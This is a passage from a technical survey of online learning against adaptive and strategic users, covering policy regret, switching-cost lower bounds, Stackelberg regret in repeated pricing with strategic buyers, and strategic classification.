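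Arora, Dekel and Tewari use an action like this to show that a learner can achieve low regret without doing well. The learner can lower its regret by reducing its own loss, but also by provoking the user into raising the loss of every alternative.

### Policy regret

To allow for reactions, write ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the loss in round t after the learner has taken the actions a₁ to aₜ. The user decides before the first round how to react to every possible sequence. Ordinary regret against action a is the expected value of

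Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) − Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a),

where only the last action in each term changes. Policy regret replaces the whole history:

policy regret = E[Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)] − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a, …, a).

Ordinary regret and policy regret are equal when the user is oblivious, because the learner's earlier actions don't affect how the user reacts later. With the user who tires, the assistant that always answers in detail has an ordinary regret of 0 and a policy regret of 9,999.

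*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that policy regret and ordinary regret can be incompatible, so that every learner with sublinear regret of one kind has linear regret of the other. Policy regret is therefore not just a stricter version of ordinary regret. For example, suppose the user would rather have a detailed answer now, but reading it leaves them tired in the next round. The loss is 0.2 if the current answer is brief, plus 0.8 if the previous answer was detailed. Always answering briefly gives a loss of 0.2 per round, and always answering in detail gives a loss of 0.8.

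If the assistant answers briefly in a share q of the rounds, its ordinary regret against detailed answers is about 0.2qT, because switching to a detailed answer without the user noticing would save 0.2 each time. Its policy regret against brief answers is about 0.6(1 − q)T. The two can't both be sublinear, because the first requires q to go to 0 and the second requires q to go to 1. EXP3 has low ordinary regret here, so it learns to answer in detail and loses about 0.8 per round.

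### A user who never forgives

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every user who reacts. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with a user who reacts only to the learner's first action. The user knows the learner's algorithm and picks the action y that it is most likely to take first, which has a probability p of at least 1/K. Every action has a loss of 0 in the first round. In later rounds, every action has a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was y, and 0 otherwise.

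The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1). Any fixed action other than y would have had zero loss, so the policy regret is at least p(T − 1). With ten styles and 10,000 rounds, that is about 1,000. The ordinary regret is zero, since all actions have the same loss in every round. Full feedback wouldn't help, because the learner has to choose its first action before it receives any feedback.

A user can also defeat a particular algorithm without penalising it for ever for one mistake. Suppose the assistant runs EXP3, and the user runs a copy on the assistant's history and sets each style's loss to its current probability in the copy. More probable styles then have higher losses, which pushes the probabilities towards equality. With ten equally likely styles, the assistant loses 0.1 per round. If it had used one style throughout, the copy would have made that style less and less likely, and the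 total loss would have been sublinear. EXP3's policy regret is therefore linear.

This is consistent with the √T guarantees of EXP3.P and EXP3-IX against adaptive users, because bounds of that kind concern ordinary regret, as *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* points out.

### Playing each action in blocks

Learning becomes possible again if the user forgets older actions. A user has a memory of m if the loss in round t depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. An oblivious user has a memory of 0, the user who tires has a memory of 1, and a user whose reactions arrive m rounds late has a memory of m.

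Arora, Dekel and Tewari turn any bandit algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret against such users. They divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, where τ is greater than m, and treat each block as a single round of the original algorithm, the base learner:

1. The base learner draws an action at the start of the block.
2. The learner plays that action in all τ rounds.
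3. The base learner receives the average loss over the block and updates once.

Suppose the base learner's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), even if the losses depend on its earlier actions. To bound the policy regret against a fixed action a, first imagine that the learner could secretly switch to a for a whole block. The base learner's regret on the T/τ block averages is at most R(T/τ), and each average covers τ rounds, so secretly switching in every block would reduce its total loss by at most τR(T/τ).

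The secret switches may not cost the same as playing a from the beginning, because in the first m rounds of a block the user still remembers earlier actions. The difference is at most 1 per round, or m per block and Tm/τ in total. After those m rounds, the user remembers only a, and the losses are identical. Finally, up to τ rounds may be left over at the end if τ doesn't divide T. Adding everything up gives

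policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer blocks increase the first term, because the base learner updates less often, and reduce the second, because the user's memory covers a smaller part of each block. If R(J) is √J, ignoring constants, the first term is √(Tτ). Setting τ = T^(1/3) then gives a bound of about (m + 1)T^(2/3). For a million rounds, τ is 100 and the bound is about (m + 1) · 10,000. If the user remembers three actions, the bound is about 40,000, or 0.04 per round.

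The constants matter in practice. Arora, Dekel and Tewari use the bound √(7JK ln K) for EXP3 against adaptive users. With ten styles, their block length τ is about 18 rounds and the bound is about 54,000(m + 1). For m = 3 that is 218,000, or 0.22 per round. The learner can run this method without knowing m, but knowing m allows a better block length. With m = 3, blocks of about 61 rounds reduce the bound to about 148,000. With the best block length, the bound grows in proportion to m^(1/3) instead of m + 1. A learner that knows m can also leave the first m losses out of each average, and the base learner then needs a guarantee only against oblivious users.

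In general, a base learner with regret of order J^q gives policy regret of order T^(1/(2 − q)). *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) applies this to the feedback graphs described earlier. Up to logarithmic factors, the rate rises from √T to T^(2/3) on strongly observable graphs and from T^(2/3) to T^(3/4) on weakly observable ones.

A user who remembers only the previous round can still be affected by much older actions, because users can store information in their own behaviour. For example, a user might reject an answer if the previous answer was detailed or if they rejected the previous answer. This user looks back only one round, but a single detailed answer makes them reject every later answer. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues identify this problem in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) and prove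 that it can make sublinear regret impossible in their setting, even if every player remembers only one round. Blocking works only if the learner's old actions stop affecting the losses entirely, including through the user's own behaviour.

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) limits the size of the user's reactions instead. The user may remember everything, but the learner's past actions can change the losses by only about √T in total. This assumption neither implies nor follows from a short memory. A user who reacts sharply to every change of style needs to remember only one action, but can easily exceed the limit.

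### Why switching makes T^(2/3) unavoidable

Suppose the losses are oblivious, except that the user adds a loss of 1 whenever the assistant changes its style. To apply this switching cost, the user needs to remember only the assistant's previous action, and an assistant that keeps one style never incurs it. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) prove in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that for every bandit learner there are losses that make its regret, including switching costs, at least of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Blocking therefore achieves the best possible rate in T for users with a short memory, again up to logarithmic factors.

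*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* explains the idea with two actions. Both losses follow the same random walk, which moves up or down by about 1 in each round, but one action is always better by ε. A learner that stays with one action sees only the walk, so it can't tell which action is better. It gets evidence only when it switches, and the random step in that round hides most of the difference. It therefore needs about 1/ε² switches to identify the better action. With a million rounds and ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 switches, and each adds 1 to its loss. A learner that switches much less often can't tell the actions apart, so it loses an extra 0.01 in about half of the rounds, or 5,000 in total. Both totals are of order T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds.

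If the losses were independent from round to round, the learner could estimate each action's average loss with very few switches, by playing one action for a long time and then the other. The random walk prevents this, but after a million steps of size 1 it has typically moved about 1,000, far outside the range from 0 to 1. Shrinking the steps to about 0.001 would keep it in range, but a difference of 0.01 between the actions would then be obvious after a single switch.

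Dekel and colleagues solve this with a walk in which each round builds on a chosen earlier round, instead of always the previous one. To choose that round, they write the current round's number in binary and change its last 1 to a 0. Round 180 (10110100) therefore adds a random step to the value from round 176 (10110000). In a million rounds, each value is the sum of at most 20 steps, so the losses almost certainly stay in range. Each switch also separates at most 20 rounds from the rounds they build on, which limits what the learner can find out from it. The explicit bound is only about 6 for two actions and a million rounds, so the theorem is informative about how regret grows rather than about its size.

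With full feedback, a learner can compare all the actions without switching, and known algorithms keep both the regret and the number of switches to order √T. But Feng and Loh show that other users with a memory of one action can force regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms, even under full feedback. Their user delays each loss by one round, so the loss in round t is that of the action taken in round t − 1, plus a penalty for any switch. The learner sees the loss for every current action, but each includes the same delayed loss from the one action it took before, so it learns no more than a bandit learner would.

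The best possible policy regret, up to logarithms and for a fixed number of actions, is as follows:

| User | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious, plus a cost for each switch | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Remembers the last m actions (m ≥ 1) | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Remembers everything | T | T |

Arora, Dekel and Tewari asked whether blocking was necessary or whether EXP3 might have low policy regret without it. Dekel and colleagues show that EXP3 does need a change of this kind. On some sequence of losses, any bandit algorithm whose ordinary regret is of order √T must switch actions on the order of T times, up to logarithmic factors. If each switch adds 1 to the loss, the algorithm's policy regret is then almost linear in T.

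Thirteen years later, Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, found the exact rate, which is K^(1/3) T^(2/3) / (ln(2 + T/K))^(2/3) when T is much larger than K. The divisor is about 5 for ten actions and a million rounds, so playing one action throughout each block is not quite optimal. Gan's learner usually compares two actions within a block by switching between them at a random time. It compares their average losses over the 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds on each side of the switch, so the rounds closest to the switch get the most weight. Losses close together in time are likely to share the same background movement, so their difference reveals more about the actions.

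The learner also makes short detours to a newly drawn action, and a high loss makes a detour more likely. Repeating an action makes estimates noisier if its losses tend to be high in the same rounds. But leaving after a high loss also avoids the most loss in that case, which cancels the extra error in the regret bound. Gan proves the result for oblivious losses with a switching cost of 1, not for every user with a short memory.

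With switching costs, too, ordinary regret can be misleadingly high. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (2018) reports that an adaptive adversary can then force linear regret on any algorithm. For example, a user might give a loss of 1 to whichever style the assistant used last and 0 to all others. The assistant loses 1 in every round, from the user if it stays or from the switching penalty if it switches. Over T rounds with K styles, some fixed style has a total of at most about T/K on the losses that occurred, so the assistant seems to have done badly. But an assistant that always used one style would also have lost about T, so the policy regret is close to zero.

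### When the other side is also a player

In a repeated game, the user is another player who responds to earlier rounds, usually to gain something. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always gives a higher payoff in the current round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues use payoffs of 0.2 each when both defect and 0.6 each when both cooperate. If both players have sublinear ordinary regret, their average play converges to defection. If both play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move, each gets 0.6 per round. But each then has linear ordinary regret, because this measure holds the other player's moves fixed, and defecting against those moves would have given a higher payoff every round.

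Arora, Dinitz and colleagues find that the conflict disappears if both players use stable algorithms, which change little when the opponent's last m actions change. If S(T) bounds the total change in the opponent's strategy over T rounds, a player's policy regret is at most its ordinary regret plus a constant times S(T). For EXP3 and Hedge, S(T) is m√T, so two EXP3 players each have policy regret of order √T when m is fixed. Tit-for-tat isn't stable, because it copies the opponent's last action.

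This guarantee uses a limited form of policy regret, which replaces only the last m actions at each point in the history. It doesn't account for where a slow learner would have ended up if its opponent had played differently for thousands of rounds. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues also object that stability rules out players who respond to recent events, as most people do.

Their alternative, repeated policy regret, compares the player with strategies that can themselves react, such as tit-for-tat. They prove that sublinear regret is then impossible in general unless the comparison strategy changes slowly and neither it nor the opponents can respond in a completely different way to every possible history. Their positive results assume either that the influence of older rounds fades exponentially, or that memory is bounded and every player keeps some randomness in their choices. One algorithm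 reduces average regret to ε in on the order of Δ/ε⁴ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the total change in the opponents' and comparison strategies over time. If Δ stays bounded, the total regret over T rounds is of order T^(3/4).

### Learning a fixed reaction rule

The T^(2/3) lower bound relies on losses that keep changing. If the user's reactions follow a fixed rule, the learner can study the rule and needs to change its behaviour less often. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, proves a policy regret bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for this kind of setting. The game has T episodes of H steps each, and both sides see only partial signals of its hidden state. In every episode the learner chooses a policy, a complete plan for how to act on what it sees, and the opponent responds with its own policy.

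The result depends on four main assumptions:

- The opponent's response is a fixed function of the learner's last m policies.
- The response varies smoothly, so a small change in how the learner appears to behave causes only a small change in the response.
- Any two possible versions of the game's hidden workings produce noticeably different observations within a few steps.
- The learner starts with a set of models that contains the true one, and no model in the set gives any possible sequence of observations a probability close to zero.

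The algorithm keeps all the models that fit its data well and picks the policy that would do best under the most favourable of them. It plays this policy for m − 1 episodes, so that the opponent's response settles, and discards the data from them. It then continues with the same policy up to a limit, which doubles from 2 episodes to 4, 8 and so on, but stops early if the new data contradict the chosen model. Without this test, the algorithm could keep playing a poor policy for a constant share of all episodes. Over a million episodes, the doubling schedule requires only about 20 policies, and early stops add more.

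Arora's bound is of order H√(βdT) + mH log T, up to logarithms, where d measures the complexity of the set of models and β measures how much evidence the learner needs to reject one. A lower bound of order √(dT) holds even if the observations reveal the state and the opponent never reacts, so the bound's dependence on T and d is essentially optimal. But d can be very large. With ten states, two actions and five possible signals for each side, and two steps needed to tell models apart, the estimate for d is about 250,000 per step of an episode. The bound is then no better than the maximum possible regret until T is larger than that. The algorithm must also find the best combination of policy and model exactly, which may take far too much computation.

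### Agents that learn from their own notes

*Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies policy regret to language-model agents that write down lessons from earlier tasks and reuse them, while the model's weights stay fixed. It compares the agent with other complete procedures, each of which would have built up its own notes and met the environment's reactions to its own actions, so an alternative procedure can't use a note that only the actual agent wrote.

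Their theorems, all checked in the proof language Lean, give sufficient conditions for sublinear regret. The conditions require, among other things, that the agent find good reusable instructions reliably enough and that the differences between the real agent and an idealised version of it add up to a sublinear amount. The regret bound also contains a term of about hT/b, where b is the length of a run with the same instructions and h is an allowance for the environment's response to a change. This term has the same form as Tm/τ in the analysis of blocking and likewise grows linearly if the runs have a fixed length.

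Anyone applying Li and colleagues' theorem has to show that its conditions hold, so the paper doesn't identify a new general class of environments that react to the learner and still allow learning. Li and colleagues show that the conditions hold for a constructed example with k² + k tasks, where the regret is at most about 3.7k. For k = 100, that is about 370 over 10,100 tasks, while an agent that never reflects has a regret of 10,100. The comparison covers only two alternatives, immediate repair and no reflection. Their nearly matching upper and lower bounds apply to a separate problem with oblivious losses, a penalty for switching and feedback that is often missing.

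## Users with goals of their own

The user who permanently punishes a bad first action can force linear policy regret on any learner, but gains nothing by doing so. Many real users have goals of their own. A bidder wants a low price and a loan applicant wants the loan, and neither will sacrifice that goal just to hurt the learner. When users' goals are known, the learner can predict how they will respond to a rule, and can sometimes choose rules that make honesty their best option.

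### Stackelberg regret

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600. Applicants can add up to 30 points with tricks, such as opening another credit card, that don't make them more likely to repay. Those with a true score of 580 default and those with 610 repay. The defaulters raise their scores to 600 and get their loans, so the lender sees only scores of 600 and 610. A cutoff of 601 would separate the two groups in that data, but the defaulters would have responded to it by raising their scores to 601. A cutoff of 611 would work, since the defaulters can't get past 610 and the others need just one more point.

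In game theory, a Stackelberg game has a leader who commits to an action and a follower who sees it and chooses the best response. Stackelberg regret applies this idea to learning. Write xₜ(h) for the features that user t shows when facing rule h, and ℓₜ(h, x) for the loss of rule h on features x. Then

Stackelberg regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(hₜ, xₜ(hₜ)) − min_h Σₜ ℓₜ(h, xₜ(h)).

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) uses this definition. Like policy regret, it lets users react to the alternative rule, but it also assumes they react in their own interest.

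### A buyer who can wait

A seller offers an item, such as an advertising slot, to the same buyer in each of T rounds. Every item is worth v to the buyer, where v is a number between 0 and 1 that the seller doesn't know. In each round the seller posts a price and sees only whether the buyer accepts. The buyer knows the seller's algorithm. Advertising exchanges often work like this, because many of their auctions attract a single bidder, and in those auctions only the reserve price matters.

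Suppose v is 0.8 and there are 1,000 rounds. If the buyer accepts every price below 0.8, a seller that learns well will soon charge almost 0.8, leaving the buyer with almost no gain. If the buyer instead refuses the first ten offers, it gives up at most 10 × 0.8 = 8. If the price then stays at 0.4 for the other 990 rounds, the buyer gains 990 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 396.

Ordinary regret does not reflect the seller's loss. If the buyer never accepts more than 0.4, the best fixed price in hindsight is 0.4, which would have earned 400. The seller earned 396, so its regret is only 4. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) calls such a guarantee "fairly useless". Policy regret is just as low, because the buyer accepts any price up to 0.4 regardless of earlier prices.

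But the buyer has a reason to follow this plan only while the seller is learning from it. A buyer who knows that the price will be 0.79 in every round, whatever they do, gains nothing by refusing. Stackelberg regret therefore compares the seller with a fixed price of v, or a hair below it, that the buyer always accepts:

regret = Tv − Σₜ aₜpₜ,

where pₜ is the price and aₜ is 1 if the buyer accepts and 0 otherwise. In the example it is 800 − 396 = 404.

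The lowest regret the seller can guarantee depends on the buyer's patience. Suppose the buyer counts a gain in round t at γ^(t−1) of its face value, and let T_γ be the sum of these weights, which is about 1/(1 − γ) when T is large. Amin and colleagues prove that for every seller algorithm there is a value v that makes the regret at least T_γ/12. If the buyer doesn't discount the future, T_γ equals T, so the worst-case regret grows linearly with T and is at least 833 over 10,000 rounds.

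Their proof reduces the repeated sale to a single sale. A buyer can always act as if they had a different value, so the seller's algorithm amounts to a list of deals from which the buyer picks the best. No list can bring the seller's revenue within 1/10 of v for every v, because any deal cheap enough for a low-value buyer is also open to a high-value buyer.

The obstacle is that the buyer has a reason to distort the seller's estimate of v as soon as the seller uses that estimate to set prices. If the seller instead posts random prices and ignores the answers, the buyer has no reason to lie, and the seller can estimate v accurately.

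### Making lies unprofitable

Sublinear regret therefore requires a buyer who is less patient than the seller. Advertisers are often less patient, because showing an ad to someone who looked at a product today is worth more to them now than next month. The factor γ can also represent the probability that the buyer will still be in the market in the next round.

With γ = 0.9, refusing ten offers can leave the buyer worse off. If the price is 0.5, a buyer with v = 0.8 gives up about 1.95 after discounting. Even if the price then stays at 0.4 forever, the buyer gains only about 1.39 from all later purchases.

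A buyer loses much less money by lying when the seller reacts quickly. A seller using binary search starts at a price of 0.5 and, if the buyer refuses it, never charges more than that. The buyer gives up 0.3 in the first round and gains at least 0.3 in every later round. Those gains are worth about 2.7 in total.

Amin and colleagues solve this by cutting the price slowly. Their algorithm starts at a price of 1, multiplies it by √T/(1 + √T) after each refusal, and leaves it unchanged after a purchase. With T = 10,000 rounds, each refusal lowers the price by about 1%. If γ = 0.9 and v = 0.8, the buyer starts accepting by round 33, when the price is about 0.73, so the seller's regret is at most about 750. In general, the regret is at most of order T_γ√T.

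Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, show that no algorithm that only lowers its price until the first purchase can achieve regret below order √T, even against an honest buyer. Their algorithm can raise or lower the price, but it repeats any refused price for r rounds, so a buyer who lies must forgo r purchases before the price falls. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and r = 50, a buyer facing binary search refuses the first price of 0.5 only if their value is below about 0.54.

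The same trick works with a faster search by Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton. Their algorithm raises the price in small steps until the buyer refuses, because a refusal can lose the seller an entire sale, while a price slightly below v loses only the difference. Each such phase adds a roughly constant amount to the regret and squares the width of the interval that must contain v, so a width that starts at 1/2 is below a millionth by the sixth phase. With honest buyers, the regret is therefore of order log log T, and no posted-price algorithm can do better. Drutsa (2019) reports in *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* that the PRRFES algorithm was the first to match this rate against buyers with a fixed γ below 1.

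Delay is a more general way to make lies unprofitable. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022), the learner waits D rounds before using an answer. Everything the user can gain after D rounds is worth at most γ^D/(1 − γ) today, so the user won't sacrifice more than that to mislead the learner. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 70 rounds reduces that bound to less than 0.01. The learner then needs only an algorithm that tolerates small errors. For the sale, Haghtalab and colleagues use binary search with a margin of error, and during each delay the seller charges a price it already knows is safe.

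*The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) removes the dependence on T by offering two options instead of one price. If the seller knows that v is between 0.5 and 1, it offers the whole item for 0.625 or half of it for 0.25, where "half" may mean a lower tier of service or a 50% chance of getting the item. A buyer with v = 0.8 gains 0.175 from the first option and 0.15 from the second. A buyer with v = 0.7 gains more from the second. The choice reveals whether v is above 0.75, as a posted price of 0.75 would, but the seller also earns 0.25 from a buyer with a lower v.

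The seller repeats each menu for a whole phase and permanently stops selling if the buyer switches options partway through. Phases get longer as the interval narrows, but the loss per round falls faster, so the total loss converges. Zuo proves that T_γ is also the best possible rate for menus.

| Seller's method | Regret, up to constant factors | With γ fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow price cuts | T_γ √T | √T |
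| PRRFES | T_γ log T_γ log log T | log log T |
| Binary search with delays | log T + T_γ log T_γ | log T |
| Menu of two options | T_γ | Constant |

All four bounds require v to stay the same across rounds. If v is drawn afresh at random in each round, Haghtalab and colleagues obtain regret of order √T + T_γ, up to logarithmic factors, under mild conditions on the distribution.

### People who alter their features

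In online strategic classification, a new person arrives in each round and wants a positive decision. The learner knows a graph with a node for every possible set of features and an edge for every change a person can make. The learner announces a rule, and anyone the rule would reject moves to a neighbouring node that the rule accepts, if there is one. The learner sees only the features after any change, but it then learns the true label, even for people it rejected.

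The halving algorithm makes at most log₂ K mistakes when inputs are honest, but it can fail in every round when users can change their inputs to get accepted. Suppose there are ten certificates, and each of ten rules accepts only the holders of a different one. A qualified applicant without a certificate could obtain any of them, so every rule would have accepted this applicant. But a majority vote accepts no certificate, because each gets only one vote out of ten. The learner rejects the applicant and has no grounds for discarding any rule, so it repeats the mistake with the next such applicant.

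Ahmadi and colleagues give a deterministic algorithm that makes at most on the order of Δ ln |𝓗| mistakes if some rule in the class 𝓗 is perfect, where Δ is the largest number of changes available to any user. They also show that an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make Δ − 1 mistakes.

Randomising helps only if the learner reveals which rule it has drawn before people respond, contrary to the usual advice to hide the draw. If the lender picks one of the ten certificates at random and keeps the choice secret, a qualified applicant who obtains one certificate has a 10% chance of acceptance. If the lender announces its choice, the applicant gets the right certificate and the loan. An unqualified applicant who can get only one particular certificate still has a 10% chance. The adversary must select the applicants before the draw. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that keeping the draw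 secret can force linear regret, while announcing it makes sublinear regret possible.

Their best rates for the open version were T^(3/4) against an adaptive adversary, up to logarithmic factors, and √(T |𝓗| ln |𝓗|) for plain EXP3. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) improves on these rates with one of order √(T log |𝓗|), the same as for honest users with full feedback.

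The improvement comes from recognising when people have shown their original features. If the learner accepts everyone, nobody has a reason to change their features, so the learner can use the graph to calculate the loss of every rule. The earlier T^(3/4) algorithm relied only on such rounds, which incur high loss. Hutton and colleagues add that rejected people haven't altered their features either, since they would have done so only to gain acceptance. Every rejection therefore gives the learner full information without additional loss.

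This is enough because all rules that would accept a given person, with or without a change of features, have the same loss. The learner only has to estimate how the losses of the rules that would reject the person differ from that loss, and drawing any of these rejecting rules reveals the losses of all rules. As in the proof for EXP3, the probability of seeing this information cancels the variance of the estimate, but here no factor of |𝓗| remains. With 1,024 rules and 10,000 rounds, the learner accepts everyone in about 2.6% of rounds.

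The rule "accept everyone" may not be in 𝓗, and a learner that can't use it may make many more mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 rules, each accepting the holders of a different certificate. Unqualified applicants can forge every certificate except one, and their original features show which one, so only one rule keeps them out. If the learner tries any other rule, the applicant forges the certificate that rule requires, and the learner finds out only that this certificate can be forged. It makes about 500 mistakes on average before finding the right rule. A learner that can accept everyone does so once, sees the original features, and makes only that one mistake.

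Hutton and colleagues turn this example into a lower bound of order

min{√(T log n) + n, √(Tn log n)}

for every learner confined to its own class of n rules. This exceeds the unrestricted rate when T is less than about n²/log n, or roughly 145,000 rounds for 1,000 rules. After that, the extra n no longer changes the order of the regret.

Strategic behaviour adds many mistakes even when some rule is perfect. For n rules and T rounds, Hutton and colleagues propose a learner that accepts everyone with probability √(ln n / T) and otherwise uses a random rule not yet eliminated. Accepting everyone eliminates many rules if many of those remaining would misjudge the next person, and if few would, a random remaining rule is probably right. With 1,024 rules and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 520 mistakes, compared with ten for halving with honest people. They also prove that some problems force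 any learner to make on the order of min{√(TL), LΔ} mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension, and their upper bounds match this up to a factor of log Δ.

### Outcomes only for accepted applicants

A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) studies this one-sided feedback when applicants can also alter their features. Each applicant has d features and can move them by a distance of at most δ. The lender's expected profit from accepting an applicant is a linear function of the original features, and the lender has to learn the coefficients.

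The lender first raises the cutoff by the most that applicants can add to their scores by cheating. If loans are profitable from a true score of 600 and applicants can add 30 points, the cutoff should be 630. Everyone with a true score of at least 600 can still reach it, and nobody else can. The lender then learns only from accepted applicants who score strictly above 630. Harris and colleagues assume that applicants make no more effort than they need to, so anyone who cheats stops at exactly 630, and higher scores must be genuine. If the lender learned from altered scores too, its estimates could stay wrong however much data it collected.

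The regret is of order √T, up to logarithms, if applicants are independent random draws from a sufficiently varied population. Harris and colleagues measure it against the best rule for honest applicants, a standard at least as demanding as Stackelberg regret. But the share of usable data shrinks exponentially with the number of features. A simpler method, which accepts everyone for a while and then fixes a rule, has regret of order d·T^(2/3). With ten features scaled so that δ is 0.5, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the simpler method has the better bound until there are about 10¹⁸ applicants.

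If an adversary chooses the applicants, the lender can run EXP3 on a grid of rules. It can't work out how the rules it didn't use would have done, because it doesn't know the original features of an applicant who altered them. The regret is of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), up to logarithms. For ten features and a million applicants, this is about 316,000, or 0.32 per applicant.

### Acceptance as the only feedback

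In *Learning from Acceptance*, Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali (2026) study a learner that never sees an outcome. It tries to estimate a quantity, such as a temperature, from two reports, one from an honest source and one from an adversary, without knowing which is which. The honest report has a measurement error of at most Δ. The learner announces a threshold η and accepts the reports if they differ by at most ηΔ. The adversary sees η before choosing how to distort its report.

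The adversary here earns a reward only if the learner accepts, as in some blockchain systems. It therefore wants both acceptance and a large error, whereas a pure saboteur would make the learner reject everything. The learner doesn't know how the adversary weighs these two goals. A stricter threshold limits the error but may lead to more rejections. After each round, the learner knows whether it accepted, but not how wrong its estimate was.

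The learner can still learn because it can predict the error the adversary will cause. For each threshold and probability of acceptance, there is a largest error that any distortion could cause, and the learner can calculate it without knowing the adversary's preferences. An adversary that wants both a higher probability of acceptance and a larger error will always cause that largest error. So if the learner accepts 70 out of 100 pairs of reports at some threshold, it can estimate the probability of acceptance as 0.7 and the error as the largest possible at that threshold and probability.

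The algorithm tries thresholds across the whole range and adds new ones near those that look best. Its regret against the best fixed threshold is of order T^((z+1)/(z+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where z measures how many thresholds are nearly as good as the best. If z is 1, the regret is of order T^(2/3).

### When users are more patient or less rational than assumed

Most of these guarantees depend on a correct estimate of the user's patience. Repeating each refused price 50 times deters a buyer with discount factor γ = 0.9 from refusing strategically. But if γ is 0.99, a buyer with value v = 0.8 who accepts honestly during binary search gains less than 0.4 in total after discounting. Holding out for 50 rounds gains the same buyer more than 18, because the price then stays below 0.5 permanently. The seller loses at least 0.3 in each of those later rounds, so its regret grows linearly.

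Slow price cuts don't require the seller to know γ, and they fail more gradually. Over 10,000 rounds, the buyer with γ = 0.99 waits until the price is about 0.40, which raises the seller's regret from about 750 to about 4,000. Haghtalab and colleagues handle an unknown γ in some games by running copies of their algorithm with delays of 2, 4, 8 and more rounds. Users may lie to the copies with short delays, but those with long delays get nearly honest answers, which can be used to correct the others. This increases regret by roughly a factor of log T. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (2017) extends the log log T guarantee of PRRFES to some buyers who don't discount by a constant factor per round. No method helps against a buyer who doesn't discount at all, because the T_γ/12 bound applies to every algorithm.

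The classification results avoid this problem by assuming that each person appears only once. An applicant who returns might accept a rejection now to get an easier rule later. Haghtalab and colleagues can again handle this with delays, but their regret for strategic classification is of order T^(3/4) when γ and the number of features are fixed. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues assume that the adversary considers only the current round. A patient adversary could provoke rejections at strict thresholds to make the learner adopt a looser one.

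Irrational users cause different failures. Zuo's seller permanently stops selling when the buyer switches options within a phase, so one mistake by a careless buyer can make the seller's regret linear. If a seller instead cuts prices slowly over 10,000 rounds, an accidental refusal lowers the price by only another 1%. A spiteful buyer who refuses everything leaves any seller with no revenue.

In strategic classification, the √(T log |𝓗|) bound fails if people alter their features for no benefit. For example, an applicant might obtain a certificate that the current rule doesn't accept. The learner would reject the applicant, mistake the certificate for an original feature, and miscalculate the losses of the other rules. EXP3 avoids this error because it uses only the loss of the rule it drew, and it doesn't depend on a theory of why people respond as they do. However, with 1,000 rules, its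 bound is about 32 times as large.

The lender that raises its cutoff also has to know how much applicants can inflate their scores. If they can add 50 points instead of 30, a cutoff of 630 lets in everyone with a true score of 580 or more, and regret grows linearly if applicants with true scores between 580 and 600 keep coming. If they can add only 30 and the lender sets the cutoff at 650, it turns away good applicants with true scores between 600 and 620. Applicants who inflate their scores more than they need to would contaminate the data, although Harris and colleagues can adapt their method if the excess is bounded.

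The pricing guarantees also require the seller to commit to its algorithm in advance. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) studies a seller who can't do this and doesn't know whether the buyer plans ahead or naively accepts any price up to their value v. In a sale over two rounds with v uniform between 0 and 1, naive buyers can reduce revenue when more than about 63% of buyers plan ahead. Naive buyers refuse only prices above v, so their presence makes a refusal a more convincing sign of a low value, and buyers who plan ahead refuse more often.

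Over an unlimited number of rounds, the effect can be the opposite. Earlier work found that if all buyers plan ahead and are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which the seller gives the item away every day. Patel and colleagues show that this equilibrium disappears once some buyers are naive. For any fixed level of patience, in a natural family of other equilibria, the seller earns at least a constant fraction of what it could earn with commitment, however few of the buyers are naive.

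## Feedback that is false only up to a budget

A learner can predict how users will mislead it when their goals are known, but often they aren't. A restaurant may post fake reviews of a competitor, or a bot may load an advertisement repeatedly without clicking on it, and the learner observes only the reviews and clicks. It may still be safe to assume that most of the feedback is true. Models with a corruption budget make this assumption precise. In these models, the true losses are random and an adversary may falsify them by a total of at most C. A good regret bound grows slowly with C.

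### Between chance and malice

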